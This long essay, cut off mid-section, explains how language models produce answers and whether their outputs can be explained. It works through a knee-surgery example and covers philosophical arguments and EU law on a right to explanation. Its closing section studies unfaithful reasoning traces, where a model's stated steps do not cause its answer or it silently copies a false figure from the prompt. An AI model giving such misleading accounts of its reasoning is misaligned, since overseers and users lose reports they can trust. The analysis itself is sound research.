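# Explaining the outputs of large language models, and what this means for human autonomy and independent judgement

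## What does it mean to explain a language model's output?

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces an answer by predicting one piece of text after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them questions they would once have taken to a search engine, a friend or a doctor. The model's output is the text it produces in reply to a particular input. An explanation of an output is an account of why the model produced it, which is different from a reason to think the output is true. People who ask "why did it say that?" may mean either.

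The field that tries to supply such accounts is called explainable AI. Many of its methods were developed for programs that sort and score, such as those that rate a loan as a bad risk or detect a tumour in an image. Herrera (2025) points out in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, a survey of the field, that language models complicate the task because they already answer in ordinary sentences. Readers can easily mistake an answer that sounds like reasoning for an account of how the model produced it.

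Suppose a patient types into a chatbot: "I'm 52, my knee has hurt for months and the scan shows a torn meniscus. Should I have surgery or physiotherapy?" The meniscus is the pad of cartilage that cushions the knee joint. The chatbot recommends physiotherapy first and gives a couple of tidy reasons. She then has to decide whether to follow that advice.

### How the answer comes about

The program first splits her question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. The numbers then pass through a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer as keeping a kind of running total. Each position in the text has a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network uses these lists to compute something, then adds the result back to them. Attention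 modules carry information from one position to another, so that "torn" can affect what follows "physiotherapy". Other blocks transform the information at each position and often retrieve facts. A final step turns the list at the last position into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary.

The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. Suppose the reply so far is "For a tear like yours, first try" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that only four tokens could come next. The probabilities in this example are invented.

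| Next token | Probability | Probability after sharpening (T = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| physiotherapy | 60% | 83% |
| exercise | 25% | 14% |
| rest | 10% | 2.3% |
| surgery | 5% | 0.6% |

The program can always pick the most likely token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, one in twenty replies that reach this point would continue with "surgery". That word would become part of the text to continue, so the next tokens would be ones that tend to follow a recommendation of surgery, very likely including reasons for it. A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, this squares the four probabilities, giving 0.36, 0.0625, 0.01 and 0.0025, which sum to 0.435. Dividing by that sum lowers the chance of "surgery" from one in twenty to one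 in 174.

Each token's probability multiplies the probability of the text before it. If "physiotherapy" has a probability of 0.6 and "before" then has a probability of 0.5, the pair has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The probability of a three-hundred-token reply is the product of three hundred such factors, so any exact wording is very unlikely in advance. When a program samples in this way, an explanation can at most show why a reply of this sort was probable, since chance determines which such reply appears.

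*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes text generation as a random walk from token to token, and concludes that models have no beliefs and no model of the world. Researchers agree that models sample tokens, but some dispute the paper's conclusion. Describing the sampling doesn't explain how a model computes each token's probability. Barez and colleagues survey experiments in which researchers found patterns inside models that correspond to recognisable concepts, then changed the output by altering those patterns.

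The probabilities come from training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, developers pre-train a model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. Post-training then rewards some answers and penalises others, based on what people prefer or, in areas such as mathematics and programming, on what is correct. The patient's 60% therefore reflects both how people write about torn knees and what kind of answer raters liked, and a cautious tone may come more from the raters than from the medical literature.

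Many current models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. They produce it token by token, like any other text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares models with and without a trace using a riddle about something that looks dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a trace immediately answered "sugar cube" and then explained how that fit every line (a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee). A model with a trace considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it answered "coffee bean". Because later tokens depend on earlier ones, a trace can change the answer, but only experiments can show whether it also correctly describes what caused the answer.

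Moreover, the patient is using a commercial product, which wraps the model in other software. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The company's standing instructions, called a system prompt, come before the user's first message. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, publishes one version of these instructions for each current model on its page *System prompts*. That version is used in some chats with web search turned off, and the page does not include the versions used when search is on. When a chatbot searches the web, passages from the pages it finds can also become part of the input. The text that the model continues is therefore longer than the patient's question, and she cannot see all of it.

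She cannot see all of the trace either. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI does not show these tokens, though a developer can request a summary. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns Claude's raw trace, so she can see at most a summary, which a different model writes. Recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 omit even the summary unless the developer asks for it, and several of them may refuse a request to set out their internal reasoning in the reply itself.

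### Where the opacity comes from

A system is opaque when the reasons for its output are not available to the people affected. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three forms of opacity, each of which needs a different remedy: secrecy, readers' lack of technical knowledge, and the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms themselves. The article deals with earlier software, such as spam filters and credit scoring, but the distinction applies well to chatbots too.

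Unpublished system prompts and withheld traces are cases of secrecy. Companies have reasons for it (Anthropic says it summarises traces partly to prevent misuse), but a company or a legislature could decide to end this kind of opacity at any time.

Suppose that happened, and the patient received the weights, the prompts and the training data. She would have enormous files of numbers and text that she could not interpret. She would then lack expertise, and would need teaching or, more realistically, someone who can read the material for her, as a radiologist reads her scan.

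Even with complete access to the model, the radiologist's counterpart would struggle to explain the reply the patient received. Barez and colleagues report that an analysis may find one path by which a model computed something and miss others that contributed. Most methods for tracing such paths also explain only one token at a time, and the patient's reply runs to hundreds. Researchers disagree about how far they can reduce the opacity that comes from a model's scale. Herrera adopts the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between opacity about how developers trained a model, which is often reducible, and opacity about how the network stores what it has learned, which is not. Barez and colleagues regard the present limits as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. For now, a law that forces companies to publish their prompts would address secrecy but not the problem of scale.

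### Four questions in one

When the patient asks "why did it say that?", she may want to know which part of the input mattered. A crude way to find out is to delete part of the input and see how the output changes. If taking out "I'm 52" cuts the probability of "physiotherapy" from 60% to 35% (invented figures again), then her age mattered. Input attribution methods refine this idea. They show that her age mattered but not how the model used it, and Barez and colleagues warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. The input also includes the hidden instructions and any retrieved web pages, so the part that mattered might be a paragraph from a hospital's website that she never saw.

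She may be asking what happened inside the model. To find out, researchers look for the internal components and patterns that turned the question into the reply, and test their findings by altering those patterns. They might find that her age and the word "torn" together activated a pattern that corresponds to wear and tear, and that this pattern raised the probability of "physiotherapy".

The question may instead be about the training data behind the reply. A search tool such as OLMoTrace finds passages in the output that appear word for word in the training text. Other methods estimate how much the model's behaviour would change if a given document had slightly more weight in training. Either approach might find, for example, a patient leaflet or a forum thread.

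Finally, she may want to know what justifies the claim. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source contributive if it influenced the output, and corroborative if it supports what the output asserts. Researchers use "attribution" for both, which can cause confusion. Checking a reply against outside sources, they write, "does little to explain why the model generated such an output". Nor does finding a document that influenced a reply justify the claim, because the document can be wrong, and the statistical methods sometimes flag training documents unrelated to the subject. A page that the chatbot retrieved before answering may be both contributive and corroborative, since it was part of the input and may also support the claim, but its appearance in a list of links doesn't prove that it influenced the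 answer or supports it.

Researchers could tell the patient everything about how the model produced its reply, including how her age and the word "torn" influenced it, what computation the network performed, and which leaflet the wording resembles. She still would not know whether physiotherapy is right for her, because that depends on evidence about knees.

Harvard Health's *Surgery for a torn meniscus appears to offer no benefit* reports on a Finnish trial of 146 adults aged 35 to 65 with degenerative tears, the kind that develop over time. Surgeons looked inside every knee and removed the torn tissue in half of them. After five years, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in function, quality of life or pain after exercise, and the ten-year results, published in April 2026, led to the same conclusion. The British Association for Surgery of the Knee then warned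 about who the result applies to. Its *Summary Statement to Guardian Article* (2026) notes that the trial excluded by design anyone whose tear came from an injury and anyone whose knee truly locks, the patients whom surgery most clearly helps.

The Finnish trial also compared surgery with a sham operation, so it doesn't quite answer the patient's question. A Dutch trial comes closer, because it assigned 321 patients to either surgery or 16 sessions of exercise-based physiotherapy. After five years, both groups had gained 25 to 30 points on a 100-point scale of knee function, according to the research digest NEJM Journal Watch. But 52 of the physiotherapy patients, nearly a third, had gone on to have surgery. That supports starting with physiotherapy more than it supports never operating. The time span also matters. *Long-term physical activity in middle-aged patients with meniscal symptoms*,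 a follow-up of a trial that compared exercise alone with exercise plus surgery, notes that the patients who also had surgery were better off after one year, but that the trial found no difference in pain or symptoms after ten years.

The patient's message mentions neither an injury nor locking. The same reply, produced by the same causes, would be sound advice for one 52-year-old but could be poor advice for another whose knee locks. If both typed the same message, studying the model could not show which of them had the locking knee. An explanation of the causes can still help the patient. If it shows that locking played no part in the reply, she knows to ask a doctor about it.

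### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output. Suppose the chatbot recommended physiotherapy because the patient named it last, and would have recommended surgery had she named the two options in the other order. An explanation that mentions the order is then faithful, while one that cites her age is not, even though age is a legitimate medical consideration. The simplest test is to swap the options and ask again.

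An explanation is plausible if the reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. "At your age most tears come from wear, and those usually do as well with exercise" would persuade the patient, and possibly her doctor, regardless of what the model had computed. Herrera adds truthfulness, or agreement with the facts, as a separate property. In the word-order case, that sentence could be plausible and true but unfaithful. Training on human preferences presumably favours plausibility, because raters can judge whether an explanation is convincing but cannot see what caused the answer.

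### Autonomy and independent judgement

Autonomy means governing one's own life by aims and reasons that one can endorse on reflection. Suppose the patient is a nurse who has to be back on her feet within the year. She knows that any advantage from surgery may have faded after ten years, but she decides that the coming year matters more to her and would stand by that choice if questioned. Her decision to have surgery is autonomous, even if it goes against the chatbot's advice and most of the trial evidence. If she had chosen physiotherapy only because it came first in a confidently worded answer, without asking whether it suited her aims, it would be less clear that her choice was autonomous. Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy also requires an explanation of the advice.

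Independent judgement is the capacity to weigh reasons, reach a view and suspend it when the evidence is too thin, with or without advice. A person can act autonomously without exercising much of it. For example, a patient may decide, on reflection, to leave a decision about her knee to a surgeon she trusts. Someone can also read a chatbot's reply and still judge independently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues fear that fluent answers give people "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". That labour can be modest. The patient could notice that nobody has asked whether her knee locks, and put off deciding until a doctor has examined it.

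## Why would deciding for oneself require an explanation, and when is one owed?

Philosophers who defend a right to explanation mostly write about people whom an institution has refused a job, a loan or a benefit with the help of a program that nobody can explain to them. The patient with the torn meniscus has only asked for advice, which she can ignore. Whether anyone owes her an explanation depends on how much of the argument for explaining decisions to rejected applicants also applies to her.

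### Self-advocacy

Vredenburgh, in *The right to explanation*, compares such applicants to Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* whom officials arrest and eventually execute without ever telling him the charge. In one of the real cases, Washington, D.C. introduced a scoring model called IMPACT in 2009 to identify weak teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find no one to tell them why.

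The argument borrows an account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit needs justifying, because it burdens them and sometimes other people too. The justification runs like this:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to put their interests and values to decision-makers and to further them within an institution's rules.
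2. Opaque decisions are a standing threat to that interest.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
4. Decision-makers can provide suitable explanations at a tolerable cost, meaning one that nobody affected could reasonably reject.
5. People subject to such decisions therefore have a right to explanation.

Informed self-advocacy includes commenting on a rule before it takes effect, planning how to comply with it, and challenging officials who misapply it. Vredenburgh considers the interest in such self-advocacy weighty only in institutions that are hierarchical and that people cannot realistically avoid. A state can punish people whether or not they agreed to its laws, and employers and lenders control things that most people can hardly do without. In such institutions, a few people hold the power, while knowledge of the rules is spread across many departments.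 Computer programs can make this worse, as when a gig-work platform automatically drops workers whose ratings fall below a certain level.

For most people, evidence of unfairness is not enough to contest a decision without an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, took a personality test for each, and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination from this limited evidence and filed a complaint with the federal agency for equal employment. Vredenburgh asks what would have happened to an applicant whose father was not a lawyer. Most people who learn that a test result or credit score counted against them don't know what the employer took it to show, or that it may not show that at all. To contest the decision,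 they need the employer's reasons for thinking the measure appropriate.

The premise about the burden of explaining is harder to defend. A short explanation may leave out what mattered, while a complete one may be too difficult for anyone but a specialist. Giving each person an individual explanation would also require the decision-maker to collect and document a lot of information. Vredenburgh therefore asks for a general description of the rules, the reasons for them, and free access to experts who can help people use both.

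An Australian program for detecting welfare fraud shows that a general description of a system can be enough for people to contest its decisions. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in periods when they had earned none, and the government sent them mistaken demands for repayment. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their own debts were wrong without knowing how the program had handled their file. Indiana's automation of welfare decisions shows why people also need experts. Claimants received notices that read "failure to cooperate", which might mean a missing signature, and they no longer had a caseworker to ring and ask.

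For Vredenburgh, the explanation owed depends on the stakes. If a decision can do serious harm and people have no chance to understand how to meet its rules, the institution may not use the opaque procedure. When the institution distributes benefits, rougher explanations are enough, provided that applicants are equally well placed to use them. An explanation is also of little use to someone who has nowhere to appeal.

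This is more modest than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests. The people concerned would learn which rules an institution applies and why, but Vredenburgh does not generally require an account of how a program arrived at a particular output.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have even this right in most cases. They consider explanations of single bureaucratic decisions, explanations of whole automated systems, and explanations that citizens might demand because they think a state must justify its power in terms they can all accept. They argue that each is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or less effective than some alternative at giving people what they want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science. They grant that sometimes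 only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

Their objection has some force against the claim that explanations protect people better than the alternatives, and Vredenburgh's own material supports the objection. American discrimination law relies on statistical patterns in hiring and calls on an employer to justify a procedure once a troubling pattern appears. An auditor with the hiring records could find that pattern before any applicant had received an explanation. But audits do much less for an applicant who wants to know how to qualify next time, because that requires the employer to state what it is looking for.

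Cordasco and Véliz challenge the argument on different grounds in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. They say that an explanation must be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone else can check it, to serve self-advocacy. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria instead of fixing them in advance.

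A hospital choosing a surgeon to lead a new knee unit could face this conflict. During the interviews, the committee may realise that how candidates handle disagreement matters more than how many operations they have performed. If members may rely only on what they can state and prove afterwards, they will be tempted to go back to counting operations, and may appoint the worse surgeon. Cordasco and Véliz find a structurally similar trade-off in AI systems. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself justify a general right to an explanation, and that when an organisation does owe people a detailed explanation, it does so for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

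This objection largely does not apply to welfare claims, because the law fixes in advance who qualifies. The objection is more damaging to Vredenburgh's suggestion that an institution can let a complex model decide and use simpler rules to explain the result. If the simpler rules differ from what the model did, the explanation is unreliable, and Vredenburgh acknowledges that a misleading explanation can create an illusion of understanding. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) report that critics make a similar complaint about methods that approximate an opaque model after the fact, which they dismiss as rationalisation.

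Still, an accurate model does not guarantee that the institution using it will make accurate decisions, because staff have to notice when the model is wrong. If they cannot see the reasons for its outputs, they may miss errors that they would have caught with a slightly less accurate but more intelligible program. Only experiments with users can show how often that happens.

### Shaping one's own life

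Vaassen (2022) argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that opacity can harm people even when every decision is a good one, whereas much of this dispute is about catching bad decisions. Vaassen imagines that all applications for government jobs go through a program called GOV-1, which scores a questionnaire. No committee or other program chooses better candidates. The public trusts it, the government answers for its mistakes, and rejected applicants can ask for a review that does not use AI. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who hopes to work for the government cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or spend a year abroad, or whether it was a mistake to leave the student union for an extra maths course. She also cannot weigh that career against having a family or learning the sitar, because she doesn't know what the career would require.

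Vaassen takes autonomy to be the ability to shape one's life according to one's own plans and desires through deliberate action. To plan, people must know how the things they can change affect the decisions their plans depend on. Vaassen defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. A factor causally explains an outcome if changing it, while other causes stay the same, goes along with a change in the outcome or its probability. An opaque system therefore leaves people without the knowledge they need to plan, and undermines their autonomy when life-changing decisions depend on the system. It also weakens responsibility, since people have less control over whether they reach a goal if they don't know how to reach it.

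One could object that GOV-1 doesn't interfere with the student's aims. She can still choose goals that she endorses on reflection, and some philosophers think autonomy depends on how people form their desires and beliefs, whether or not they get what they want. Vaassen replies that even John Christman, who defends a view of this kind, requires a person's beliefs to be somewhat reliably connected to reality. A student who spends four years on the wrong degree because nobody would tell her what counted has lost something, though whether to call it autonomy or the means of exercising autonomy is partly a choice of words.

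The argument also implies that an explanation should have the right level of detail. The student needs patterns that hold in most circumstances, for instance that hardly anyone gets in without a degree. A report that one node in a network activated another and inhibited a third would be true but useless to her. She would gain almost as little from learning that a Twitter handle without numerals raises the chances of one narrow group of applicants by 0.02%. Researchers can look for the general patterns by varying the answers on the questionnaire and recording what GOV-1 does, without examining the program's internals. They may mistake a correlation for a cause, however, and whether these methods are reliable enough is, for Vaassen, an open empirical question to be settled case by case.

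Critics of transparency requirements point out that nobody knows what goes on in hiring committee members' brains either. Vaassen accepts the comparison. A committee that never revealed what it was looking for would threaten autonomy as much as GOV-1 does. But if a committee tells a candidate that "the references are unconvincing", even that coarse explanation shows the candidate what to work on.

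Choosing which explanation to give is harder. Many methods look for the smallest change that would have produced a different result, but what counts as small depends on the person. Someone who wants a mortgage may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move their family to another postcode. Vaassen would like people to receive a range of realistic options, but leaves open whether that is feasible.

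People can also game published criteria. Vredenburgh gives the example of a university ranking that counts mental health services as a sign of student welfare. Universities could climb the ranking by adding services without making students any better off. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions explain what tends to produce the result they want. A lender would explain what helps people repay their loans, so that applicants who act on the explanation become better borrowers. This works only if the program rewards the same things. If GOV-1 picks the best candidates by shifting combinations of small details, there may be few stable patterns to publish, and the government would lose some good employees by using a simpler program. Vaassen's argument gives autonomy weight in choosing between the two programs, but it does not show that autonomy always outweighs accuracy.

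So far, explanations have mattered because of what people can do with them. In separate work on AI in the workplace, the philosopher who made the self-advocacy argument also defends a value that does not depend on use. People reflect on where they stand towards the institutions that dominate their lives, and they cannot do so clearly without understanding how those institutions work. A warehouse worker whose shifts are allocated by a program may have no wish to appeal or to earn better ones. But without some idea of what the program is for and how it treats people, the worker cannot say whether the arrangement deserves support or only resignation. People do seem to value this understanding. Its value gives weaker support to a right, because many things are valuable without anyone having a duty to supply them. A good general description of the system would also provide most of this understanding.

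### Reasons, and who has to give them

If a doctor phones a patient, says they have a heart problem and need surgery, and hangs up without explaining, the patient has as much cause to complain as if a machine had given the same message. Some philosophers infer that a right to explanation cannot depend on whether a machine is involved. They derive the right from what they call deliberative agency, the ability to form judgements based on reasons and to act on plans for one's own reasons.

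One argument begins with the fact that people cannot deliberate about options they know nothing about. To choose between a train and a plane, a traveller needs a rough idea of what each costs and how long it takes. But a person is not wronged just because she lacks knowledge, and physicists do nothing wrong when they leave a question about the Higgs particle unanswered. She is wronged when some other person or institution has the missing knowledge, or ought to have it, and the knowledge matters to something central in her life. Withholding it then resembles lying, because it prevents her from properly understanding what she is choosing.

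On this account, the person can demand reasons. A patient who asks why her surgeon recommends an operation wants to know the reasons for having it. She would not accept an explanation of the surgeon's habits or brain activity, and a technical description of the software that read her scan would not help her either.

This argument fits medical cases well because doctors already have a duty to inform their patients. Outside medicine, the argument depends heavily on the words "ought to have it". A bank that bought a scoring program may not know why the program rejected a customer, and saying that the bank ought to know assumes much of what critics such as Karlan and Kugelberg dispute. The argument is more convincing when an institution already has the knowledge and withholds it.

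### Advice that a person can reject

The self-advocacy argument gives the knee patient no right to an explanation of the chatbot's reply. The company has no authority over her, and its program has made no decision she could appeal. She also doesn't have to satisfy any rule to get the treatment she wants. Vredenburgh confines the right to hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid, and the patient can easily choose not to use the chatbot.

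That could change if a hospital made its chatbot the only route to a physiotherapist. The program would then be applying rules she could not avoid, and she would have a claim to know them. She might have a similar claim if waits for a doctor became so long that most people had nowhere else to turn, though her main complaint would then be against the health service.

Chatbots can also help with self-advocacy. Vredenburgh allows that some of the free experts could be AI systems that answer people's questions about a decision, which would leave human staff to handle appeals. A patient whose insurer refused to pay for an operation could ask a chatbot what the exclusions in her policy mean and how to object.

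Vaassen's argument concerns decisions whose outcome a person wants to influence. The student, for example, wants GOV-1 to choose her. The patient wants her knee to work and has no particular wish to make a chatbot recommend physiotherapy, so she most needs to know what affects her knee. What influenced the chatbot's reply matters to her only indirectly, as when she learns that locking played no part in it. Not knowing what influenced the outcome is much less serious for her than for the student, because she can get a second opinion, while the student has only one government to apply to.

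Deliberative agency is more relevant to her, because she is making her own decision and needs reasons for it. But those reasons concern her knee and her plans, not the model's computation, and she can get them from a doctor or a leaflet as well as from the chatbot.

It is also unclear who would owe them to her. The company has not examined her knee and holds no medical opinion about it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an essay on people who turn to chatbots for personal advice, draws on the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who described a "responsibility gap" around learning systems. These systems' behaviour is so hard to predict that it is difficult to hold a designer or operator fully responsible for a particular outcome.

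However, the company does know a good deal about its product, including the hidden instructions, the tests it has run and the kinds of medical question the model often gets wrong. The conditions for a claim to that knowledge seem to be met, at least if the company promotes the chatbot for health questions, because the company has the information and it matters to people deciding about surgery. So the argument gives the patient some claim to a frank account of how well the system works, but a much weaker claim to an explanation of why it wrote this particular reply.

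### An expert who cannot say why

People often follow human advice that comes with little explanation. Imagine the patient sees a physiotherapist with thirty years' experience, who bends her knee, feels how it moves and says it will settle without an operation. When she asks why, the physiotherapist mentions the way the joint gives but cannot put much more into words. If she follows the advice, she is still governing her own life, because she has a reason to follow it: people with this training and experience are usually right about knees. Treatments can be as hard to explain as judgements. Vaassen cites the philosopher Alex London, who points out that common medical interventions often work by mechanisms that no patient, doctor or researcher fully understands.

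Philosophers disagree about how relying on testimony, meaning what someone else asserts, should affect a person's own reasons. On one view, the testimony of a genuine expert should replace those reasons, because a layperson who mixes in her own hunches will be wrong more often than one who adopts the expert's opinion. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) rejects this view for AI systems and proposes that a person should treat an output as a contributory reason, which she weighs with the rest of her evidence.

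The case for replacement is strongest when a system is more accurate than the person using it. If the patient overrides a good recommendation because surgery feels more decisive, weighing has made her decision worse. But she has evidence that the system lacks, such as whether her knee locks and how much pain she can put up with. She can use that knowledge if she treats the reply as one reason among several, even if she gives it a great deal of weight.

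How much weight an answer deserves depends on the source's record, but the percentage of correct answers can mislead. Suppose that of every hundred people who send the patient's message, eighty would do best to start with physiotherapy and twenty with surgery. These figures and those that follow are invented. A chatbot that recommends physiotherapy to everyone is right 80% of the time, but the patient learns nothing about her own knee from its reply, because the chance that physiotherapy suits her was 80% before she asked and is still 80% afterwards.

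Another chatbot might ask about injury and locking before it answers, and recommend physiotherapy to 72 of the eighty and, mistakenly, to four of the twenty. It would be right about 72 + 16 = 88 people, a seemingly small improvement. Of the 76 people it sends to physiotherapy, 72 should start there. A patient who gets that recommendation therefore has about a 95% chance that it is right for her, up from 80%, because the answer depends on the facts of the case. An explanation that shows what the reply depended on would help her tell the two chatbots apart. She could also tell them apart from published tests on patients whose best treatment doctors had already established, though those tests would not explain any single output.

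With human experts, other people have done much of this checking in advance. The physiotherapist has passed examinations, holds a licence that a regulator can withdraw and works among colleagues who might notice a run of bad results. The patient can ask further questions, and the physiotherapist has a duty to act in the patient's interest. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites an analysis by Biermann and colleagues that treats algorithmic advice as a credence good, the economists' term for something whose quality buyers cannot directly observe. Users judge this advice by surface cues such as professional language, interface design and a confident tone. Medical advice from a person is also a credence good, which is one reason societies license doctors.

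The comparison suggests that autonomy does not always require an explanation of the advice. A person needs some reasonable basis for trusting the source, which can be an explanation, a tested record, or an institution that answers for mistakes. When there is no such record or institution, as is often the case when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot a medical question, the person needs an explanation more. That explanation would also have to be faithful to how the chatbot produced its answer, because otherwise it would only be another superficial cue to trust it.

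### What the law gives people

European law draws a similar line between decisions and advice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions, for example with a person's explicit consent, but even then she can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An express right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, in the preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but they are not binding on their own.

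The GDPR's wording led to years of argument over whether it grants a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that it contains no legally binding right of this kind. They recommended telling people what would have changed their result, which a company can do without revealing how its model works.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of the question on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated poor creditworthiness. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person in this position to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually used on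 her data to reach the result.

It may be enough for the company to tell her how much different data would have changed the outcome, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had recommended. Giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the EU's right to explanation "now has content".

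Vaassen objected in 2022 that even minimal human involvement could take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU Court of Justice narrowed that gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human has the final word. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

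According to the compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the duty to explain a decision falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not on the provider that supplied it. The right to an explanation covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, employment and credit, but excludes safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply.

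It is hard to say when the right to explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act took effect, but on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed parts of the Act in July 2026 because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless an exception says otherwise, and the consolidated list in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* contains no exception for Article 86.

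However, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk and the duties of their providers apply only from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same date. One of the postponed duties is to supply the information that a deployer needs to give an explanation. Until December 2027, a deployer could therefore receive a request that it lacks the information to answer, or could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk, a point that Article 113 does not settle.

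The United States has no general right to an explanation. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interpreted this to mean that they could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a refusal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, though the statutory duty remains. Starting on 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require explanations of consequential decisions.

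Someone who only consults a chatbot can use neither of the European rights to explanation. However, Article 50 of the AI Act requires that she be told she is dealing with an AI system. The solicitor Jade Kowalski (2026) notes that the article's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The table compares her position with that of a patient refused an operation by a public health service that used an AI system to assess eligibility, a use that Annex III covers.

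| Rule | Patient who asks a chatbot | Patient whom a health service refuses an operation |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | No explanation, because she makes the decision herself | An explanation, if the refusal was fully automated or staff drew strongly on the system's score |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No explanation, because no organisation has decided anything about her | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, subject to the doubt about dates |
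| AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that she is dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | The same notice, if she deals with the system directly |
| GDPR, Article 15 in general | A copy of the personal data that the company holds about her | A copy of the personal data that the service holds about her |

If the patient's own surgeon uses software that reads her scan and recommends an operation, Article 22 does not apply as long as the surgeon makes a real decision. Article 86 will usually not apply either, because the Act treats medical devices as high-risk under its product-safety rules and not under Annex III. The patient relies instead on the older duty of informed consent, which requires the surgeon to tell her about the risks and alternatives before she agrees. The surgeon has that duty whether or not anyone can explain the software.

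## Can a model's own account of its answer be believed?

The easiest way for the patient to get an explanation is to ask the chatbot. If she types "Why physiotherapy?", it may reply that most tears at her age come from wear and do well with exercise. This reply is a self-explanation. Because the model's input now includes its own recommendation, the most likely continuation is an argument for physiotherapy, regardless of what produced the recommendation.

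A model's reasoning trace is a better candidate for an explanation of its answer than a self-explanation written afterwards, because the trace comes before the answer and can change it. The self-explanation cannot have influenced the answer, but it can still correctly describe what did.

### Four conditions for a faithful trace

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* against treating a trace as an explanation without further checks. They call a trace faithful if it meets four conditions.

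A step in a model's reasoning is causally irrelevant if someone can replace it with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer. In one experiment, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a reasoning trace about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.

Causal dependence means that the conclusion has to come from the stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues imagine a model working out the perimeter of a right triangle. It finds the third side correctly and then only has to add 5, 12 and 13. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may put 32 in its last step without mentioning that the number came from the prompt. The answer would then depend little on the geometry in the stated reasoning.

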